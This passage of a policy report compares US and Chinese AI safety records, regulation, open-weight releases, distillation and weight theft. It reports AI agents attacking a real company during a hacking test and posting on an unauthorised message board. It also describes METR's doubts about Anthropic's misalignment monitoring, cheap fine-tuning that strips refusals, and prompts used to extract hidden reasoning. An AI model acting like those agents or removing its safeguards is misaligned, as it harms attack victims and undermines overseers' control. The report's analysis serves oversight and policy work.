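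If agents in Countries A and B went wrong equally often for the same amount of work, A would have 40 times as many recorded incidents because its agents do five times as much work, its developers notice twice as large a share of incidents, and they publish four times as large a share of what they notice (5 × 2 × 4 = 40). Even if B's agents went wrong five times as often as A's, B would have one-eighth as many recorded incidents and would still look much safer.

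Greater use distorts a comparison of how careful developers are, but it does not distort a prediction of which country's systems will cause the next incident. In the example, A's agents cause 100 incidents and B's cause 20. The American record is therefore reasonable evidence that American systems cause more incidents in total, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an American agent is more likely to misbehave than a Chinese one on the same task.

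Disclosing an incident may also harm the developer. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests after the incidents. If testers lose access or a company loses customers after reporting a failure, later failures are less likely to become public unless the law requires disclosure.

### Comparisons with nuclear and laboratory accidents

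Because the AI record is so short, some people look to older technologies to rank countries. They compare the Soviet nuclear disaster at Chernobyl in 1986 with the much less harmful American accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and conclude that secretive, authoritarian states are more likely to have catastrophes. By analogy, China's AI industry would be more dangerous than America's.

Chernobyl is good evidence that secrecy can make an accident more likely and its consequences worse. Soviet engineers had learned by 1983 that inserting the reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous this was. After the explosion, the authorities waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat. They told the public only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

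But open societies also fail to pass on warnings, and disclosure helps only if other people act on it quickly. A valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before one did at Three Mile Island, but the lesson never reached the operators there. The Three Mile Island accident did little harm largely because the reactor had a strong containment building, which Chernobyl's lacked. In a similar AI case, OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked a real company during a hacking test. Four days later, UK AISI began its own test with internet access still open.

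A state can hide an accident for more than a decade. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role in 1992, and two years later a team of American and Russian scientists showed that most victims had been downwind of the laboratory on a single day. A short list of accidents is therefore weak evidence that a secretive country, or a secretive company in any country, is safe.

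The claim about political systems is much harder to support, because democracies have also had serious accidents and withheld information about them. In England, smallpox infected and killed a photographer at a university in Birmingham in 1978, and foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site in 2007. In China, SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, and a factory in Lanzhou released bacteria in 2019 that infected more than 10,000 people. The British government withheld the full inquiry report on the 1957 Windscale reactor fire for about 30 years.

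There have been too few severe nuclear accidents to rank political systems by their accident rates. Only two have the top rating on the international severity scale: Chernobyl, in the authoritarian Soviet Union, and the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, in democratic Japan. If authoritarian states and democracies had run reactors for equally long, a 95% confidence interval based on one such accident each would allow either group's true accident rate to be nearly 80 times the other's.

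Even a clear result for the Soviet Union might not apply to China's AI industry. The Soviet state owned the reactors and the weapons laboratory, while most Chinese frontier models are built by private companies that compete for customers. Those companies answer to a government that can suppress bad news, but they also publish model weights, which lets foreigners test their products in a way the Soviet nuclear industry never allowed.

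## Company safety policies and national laws compared

Companies' published safety policies and governments' laws are easier to compare than incident records, which aren't enough to determine whose safeguards are better. American companies have the more detailed policies. California and the European Union have laws that address catastrophic risks, while China's binding rules mostly concern what chatbots may tell the public. The effect of these policies and laws on what happens inside companies is much harder to determine.

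### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

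The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey. Five companies answered the survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese one. Seven outside experts graded the companies, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The institute gave them a summary of Chinese regulation so that they could judge Chinese companies in their own legal setting. The experts graded only the domains they knew and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then across domains, on a scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

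| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
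| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. The range of scores among the American companies is wider than the gap between those averages, and xAI ranks below two of the Chinese companies. But xAI ranks low mainly because of current harms, such as its Grok model's sexualised images of minors. It did slightly better than any Chinese company in the three domains in the table, which are more relevant to catastrophe. The grades in those domains, converted back into numbers, average roughly 1.5 for the American companies and 0.2 for the Chinese ones.

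The Chinese companies' grades partly reflect how little they disclose. The institute acknowledges that graders who rely on public information can't easily tell a company that does little on safety from one that discloses little. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which released the strongest Chinese model only weeks later, because the institute chose companies partly from Arena's rankings in April.

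### How a well-graded company can still be unsafe

OpenAI came first in risk assessment, and two graders singled it out for the breadth of risks it tests for. OpenAI said in its survey answers that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". An OpenAI team saw an agent on an unauthorised message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack and before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but nobody could have learned this from the company's published policies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a *New York Times* report that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack.

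A thorough framework can also leave the decision to people with a reason to ignore it. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and the graders couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Few frameworks set numerical thresholds, so companies have a lot of room to decide that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its graded flagship model helps people do harm.

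The grades also don't reflect how powerful a company's models are, so a company can get a better grade than another and still be more dangerous.

### The end of unilateral pause pledges

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. The company made an unusually strong promise, explained in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

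Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the graders describe the remaining commitment as a promise to consider pausing. The policy also provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them.

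thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth anything. That conclusion goes too far. A pause pledge that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, while a detailed risk report at least gives outsiders something to check. Still, the old pledge would have bound Anthropic at the moment when stopping mattered most and cost most.

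OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pledges too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes voluntary commitments eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. If conditional pledges let each company relax its protections when a serious competitor lacks similar ones, a single careless company near the frontier is enough to weaken the protections at all of them. A Chinese developer without a framework could therefore make American systems more dangerous without building a dangerous one itself, much as in the models of racing.

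### Outside examiners

METR has more information than the index's graders because companies show it unpublished material. METR (2026) used an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and four American companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples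 withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If METR is right, Anthropic, the best-graded company, is safe for a reason that weakens as its models become more capable. It has released more capable models since July.

Days before the review came out, Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Both arrangements are voluntary,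 and the assessors lack the legal powers of bank examiners.

No Chinese developer is widely known to have a similar arrangement. The nearest equivalents are CAICT's tests of companies that volunteer and the government's assessments before a public launch. Officials may learn a lot from these, but nobody has to publish the results.

### What the laws cover

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Unreleased models | Open-weight release |
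|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Yes | Yes, including internal use | Same duties, no ban |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Yes | Probably, as in California | No ban |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Yes | Probably, as in California | No ban |
| US federal order and accord | Voluntary | Mainly hacking and loss of control | Yes, if the company agrees | No specific rule |
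| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | Before sale, but not purely internal use | Covered above the compute threshold |
| China, registration and security assessment | In force | Hardly | No | Only public services |
| China, safety framework and emergency guidelines | Guidance | Yes | Partly | Framework mentions misuse |

California's SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage from one incident. Developers must also assess the risk from models they use only internally and send summaries to the state's emergency office. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

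New York gives AI developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws mostly let developers choose their own thresholds, so a company can easily comply with a vague framework. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, which the law did not require. The fines are also small. If OpenAI's annual revenue is $25 billion, it takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes.

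**Federal policy.** President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing and doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, although CAISI's separate voluntary agreements cover biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

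In practice, the government has intervened more than the order suggests. After the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic in June, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but chose not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Developers therefore face something close to a licensing system with unpublished rules.

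Six companies signed an accord in September that added internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord raised the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism.

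According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the federal task force that oversees the accord began work in October and told companies to report incidents. Companies have until 31 December to hire an auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety, and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

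Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government testers inside companies to examine models before internal use and before release, and would let CAISI make companies limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

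The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show that they meet these requirements by following a voluntary code of practice or in another way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the four risks that the code singles out: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer that follows the code sets risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimates when its models will reach that tier. The developer also reports serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious security breaches within five.

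EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or roughly $750 million for OpenAI, so the EU has much more leverage than the American states. But the duties apply to models that companies put on the European market. They largely wouldn't cover a system that an American or Chinese company runs only for its own research, although loss of control could begin with such a system. Strict law at home also doesn't guarantee that a company will be careful, since Mistral, which is French, ranks last in the index.

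**China.** Chinese regulators, unlike American ones, have a formal checkpoint before release, but they mainly use it to check for risks that aren't catastrophic. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and pass a security assessment first. They have to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately reliable. A recommended national standard from 2025 turns these requirements into tests for 31 kinds of risk, mostly related to content, fairness and reliability, so a model could pass them all and still be good at designing pathogens.

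Developers don't need to register internal research models. The rules also work poorly for open-weight models, because a regulator can inspect a company's chatbot but not the versions that other people make from its weights.

China addresses catastrophic AI risk mainly through guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and misuse of open models. Emergency guidelines from the same month sort incidents into four levels of severity and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese officials evidently take the possibility of a disaster seriously, but they don't yet require developers to test their models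 for catastrophic risks.

### Chinese pledges and the emergency-response proposal

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 update added a pledge to assess misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. The companies didn't promise to publish results, and DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the findings. One of the index's graders called such commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

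In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more specific model framework for other developers to adopt. When a system approaches a "yellow line", its developer adds protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can lead to limits on further development or release. Almost a year later, none of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a framework of its own, although Z.ai employees had helped write one for open-weight models.

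Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, propose making such frameworks compulsory by fitting them into the system Chinese officials already use for emergencies. China's emergency law divides the handling of disasters into four phases. Officials first try to prevent disasters and prepare for them, then watch for signs that one is coming, respond when it happens, and finally repair the damage. Under the proposal, a developer would announce in the first phase which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result would trigger action and what protections it would then add. In the second phase, it would run those tests at set intervals to provide early warning. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a building code that prevents fires, rather than a fire escape.

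The proposal has a practical advantage because ministries and local officials already know the four phases and their duties in them. A legal requirement would also remove the excuse that competitors in China aren't doing the same. But it would have the same weaknesses as the American frameworks unless regulators set the thresholds themselves and could check the tests. It is still an academic proposal, not government policy.

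### What leaders say about extreme risk

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and experts in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic by default, and a Chinese standards committee warned about models that can deceive people or copy themselves. American senators and company leaders described similar dangers. Chinese statements also dealt with content that might threaten the Communist Party, a concern with no real American counterpart. Because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection doesn't show how many people in either country worry about them.

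Company leaders differ in how they publicly discuss extreme risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute found that, up to late 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis regularly discussed them. OpenAI's Sam Altman had become more optimistic, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg treated deception by AI as a long-term, theoretical problem. Alibaba's leaders rarely mentioned extreme risks. DeepSeek's founder rarely speaks in public, but one of its researchers warned at a state-backed conference that AI could badly disrupt society by taking people's jobs. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, went further than most American company leaders and signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe.

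Z.ai nevertheless got an F for existential safety eight months later, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, dropped its pause pledge. Statements seem to be a better guide to what legislators will do than to what companies will do. Representative Don Beyer said in 2024 that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore, and he is now a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act.

### Would China stop a dangerous project faster?

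One reason for optimism about China is its government's power to intervene. Regulators can refuse to register an AI service offered to the public, and the emergency system assigns responsibilities in advance so that officials can move people and resources quickly. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. A Chinese company ordered to stop would have little hope of fighting the order in court or through the press.

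The US government can also act quickly, as China's can. A Commerce Department order took Anthropic's most advanced public model offline only days after its release. But the government already knew about that model, which made acting against it much easier than finding a dangerous one inside a company.

Pessimists worry that outsiders have fewer ways to learn what Chinese companies don't disclose. None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a whistleblower policy, and the Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the victim went public, journalists obtained internal emails, and OpenAI faced a lawsuit and demands from Congress, all of which gave outsiders a chance to learn what the company hadn't told them.

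A Chinese developer might tell officials about a rogue agent within hours but never tell the public. Or it might keep quiet altogether for fear of punishment, as local officials and factory managers have done in other Chinese accidents. The EU's code tries to reduce that fear by not treating an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing.

Both views could be right. Suppose Chinese officials would learn of only 40% of dangerous projects in time but stop 90% of those, while American officials would learn of 60% in time and stop 60% of those. Each government would then stop 36% of its country's dangerous projects (0.4 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.6). In this example, China would gain most from better information, while the United States would gain about equally from better information and a greater readiness to act.

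A government also has to want to use its power. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights even after British and American testers had published their findings on its hacking ability. Chinese regulators may have judged that risk acceptable. They also had a reason to allow the release, because Kimi K3 was the best evidence yet that China was catching up.

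## How models, methods and weights cross borders

After Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, the Chinese government could no longer recall the model. People abroad could download it, remove its refusals and use it against targets in a third country. Harm can therefore come from a different country than the one where the dangerous capability first appeared. Capabilities also cross borders when a rival trains on a model's answers or a thief copies its weights. Developers that lack chips can rent them in another country.

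### What an open-weight release contains

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. On 27 July, Moonshot put the model's weights on Hugging Face as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It also published a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

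Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model. According to TechInformed, some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain sizes must display its branding. These terms protect Moonshot's business but would not stop a criminal from using the model.

Open-weight developers rarely publish everything needed to recreate or fully examine a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Without it, outsiders can test the models but can't trace odd behaviour back to the data that caused it.

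A downloaded model comes without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. Its refusals are trained into the weights, but a short round of extra training on examples in which the model complies can overwrite them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten such examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough. UK AISI also found that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. Retraining Kimi K3 would cost far more because of its size.

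The $0.20 attack worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own customisation service, so closed models can have the same weakness. But OpenAI can inspect the training examples or withdraw the service, whereas nobody supervises people who alter their own copy of an open model. Moonshot could delete its page, and Hugging Face, an American company, could take the files down, but neither could erase the copies people already have. If Moonshot publishes a safer version, an attacker can keep using the old one.

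### Who publishes weights, and why

Chinese developers are short of chips, which gives them a practical reason to publish their models' weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights let a company like Moonshot draw on computing capacity that others have paid for. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to its own service.

Publishing models also attracts users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese government supports open models because it wants AI used throughout the economy and less dependence on foreign technology. Luong does not settle whether Chinese developers prefer to publish their models or do so because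 they are short of chips. If the shortage is the main reason, they may keep more of their best models closed once they have enough chips. Alibaba already keeps Qwen3.7-Max closed.

Leading American companies spend more on training and treat their methods as trade secrets, which gives them a reason to keep their weights private. Meta did much to popularise open weights with Llama in 2023, but it offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of smaller models and keep their best ones closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which came out two days later. Amazon has an open-weight model, Ergo, and the start-up Thinking Machines released its first open model, Inkling, in July 2026. In Europe, Mistral publishes weights, and a Swiss public consortium has released its model's weights, data and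 training code.

American policy still allows all this. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### How long open models take to catch up

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the gap in points makes open models look further behind than the gap in months does.

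Mozilla got a similar result from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Open models were about 4.4 months behind closed models. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on some hacking tests than on others. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Barry found a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months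 behind on cyber*.

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how many days open models took to reach the scores of earlier frontier models.

| Source and ability measured | Open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
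| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |

The gap between open and closed models in hacking ability has narrowed since 2025, when UK AISI put it at six to ten months. It may widen again, because the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026. UK AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will make similar advances.

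Open models can also be much cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

### From a closed American model to an open Chinese one

UK AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare. The dates in this example are invented, but the delay of four to seven months comes from UK AISI's tests.

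| Date | Event | Who can use the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | An American company finishes a closed model that can break into well-defended networks | Its own staff |
| 1 February | It gives selected defenders access | Staff and those defenders |
| 1 April | It releases the model with filters | Customers, within the limits of the filters |
| 1 August to 1 November | A Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model | Anyone with enough hardware |

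Suppose defenders repair 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. If they start on 1 February, 26% are still vulnerable when the open model arrives on 1 August (0.8⁶), or 13% if it arrives on 1 November (0.8⁹). If they can't start until the public release in April, the figures are 41% for August and 21% for November.

A criminal group in a third country could then remove the Chinese model's refusals and use it to attack whatever targets are still vulnerable. The capability appeared first in the United States, but the weights would be Chinese and the attack might come from neither country. This would count against China under the rule that a catastrophe counts against the country whose developer trained the system. American developers would still have had the best chance to prepare the victims, because they knew months earlier what was coming.

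Delaying the public release would gain time only if the Chinese rival needed the model's answers to catch up.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer uses a strong "teacher" model to produce training material for a "student" model, which is usually smaller. A typical project has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
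3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the sums.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

In the last step, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

**loss = −ln(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token)**

The loss is 2.3 when the student gives the right token a 10% chance, and it falls to 0.22 when that chance rises to 80%. Over many examples, the student learns the teacher's way of working through a problem as well as its answers.

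AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small project of this kind. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a company pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

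Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student model still needs chips for training. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* warns that the student may also lose the teacher model's safeguards. A developer collecting the teacher's useful answers has little reason to include its refusals in the training data.

### The American advisory and China's reply

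On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the accusations.

| Company | American models | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Organised campaigns since late 2024 |
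| Moonshot | Claude, GPT | Millions of exchanges since mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Distillation in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, among others | Collecting reasoning and trying to plant hidden instructions |
| StepFun | Not specified | Copying reasoning and coding ability in 2025 and 2026 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens by mid-2026 |

The agencies say the companies used fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. Some prompts asked a model to recount the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, to recover steps that its developer keeps hidden. Just Security reports that Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts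 to pass for ordinary customers.

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also suggested that American developers should secretly give worse answers to users they suspect of distillation. The Next Web objects that innocent customers could get those answers too and never find out.

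Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines it. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese legal specialist said this is why American companies have lobbied rather than sued.

The Chinese government rejected the charges the next day. Its Ministry of Commerce described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The ministry offered talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

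The charge of double standards has some truth. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But Chinese companies publish those models for others to use, while the American companies forbid what the agencies describe. Officials from the two countries had discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

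### How much of China's progress distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Kimi K3 shows why copying is hard to prove or rule out. An earlier statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), cites the very short time between American and Chinese releases as evidence against copying. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which is far too little time to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. But the agencies allege that Moonshot used Fable's answers for fine-tuning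 and reinforcement learning, the late stages of training, and a few weeks could be enough for those. Fable could then have added a late improvement to a model that was mostly Moonshot's own work or that owed something to older American models.

Chinese developers have contributed ideas of their own. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising very large "mixture-of-experts" models, which save computing power by using only part of the network for each token. This design is now standard at the frontier. The American agencies argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on distilled data. These claims are compatible, because DeepSeek could have made engineering advances and also copied from other models.

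Better blocking of distillation would help show how much Chinese developers depend on it. Michael Kratsios of the White House predicted in April 2026 that models built on distillation would become less reliable as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The American lead grew that autumn as developers put up new barriers to distillation, but chip supplies were also tight, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Lawfare expects Chinese companies to get around the barriers and considers chip controls the stronger tool.

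If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, China is somewhat less likely to be where dangerous systems first appear, because a developer that trains mostly on the outputs of American models will usually stay behind them. Such reliance would be less reassuring about misuse, because each American release would then help to produce an open-weight model with weaker safeguards.

### Stolen weights and rented chips

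A thief who copied a closed model's weights would get all of its ability at once. Copying a file the size of Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Limiting outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would stretch this to about two weeks and give the developer's security staff a much better chance of noticing.

The best-known leaks happened after developers shared weights with outsiders. Meta gave Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted it publicly within about a week. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Spies and insiders have also tried to steal know-how. Axios reports that American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The secrets concerned Google's chips and data centre software, not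 model weights.

No frontier developer is widely known to have lost the weights of its best closed model. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a skilled spy would leave few traces and a company might keep quiet. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, Chinese spies steal the leading American model in early 2027. This is a detailed guess, with no measured probability. In 2024, RAND researchers listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and concluded that stopping the most capable states would take far more investment. If such a theft succeeded, China would immediately catch up to the stolen model, although its chip shortage would limit how many copies it could run.

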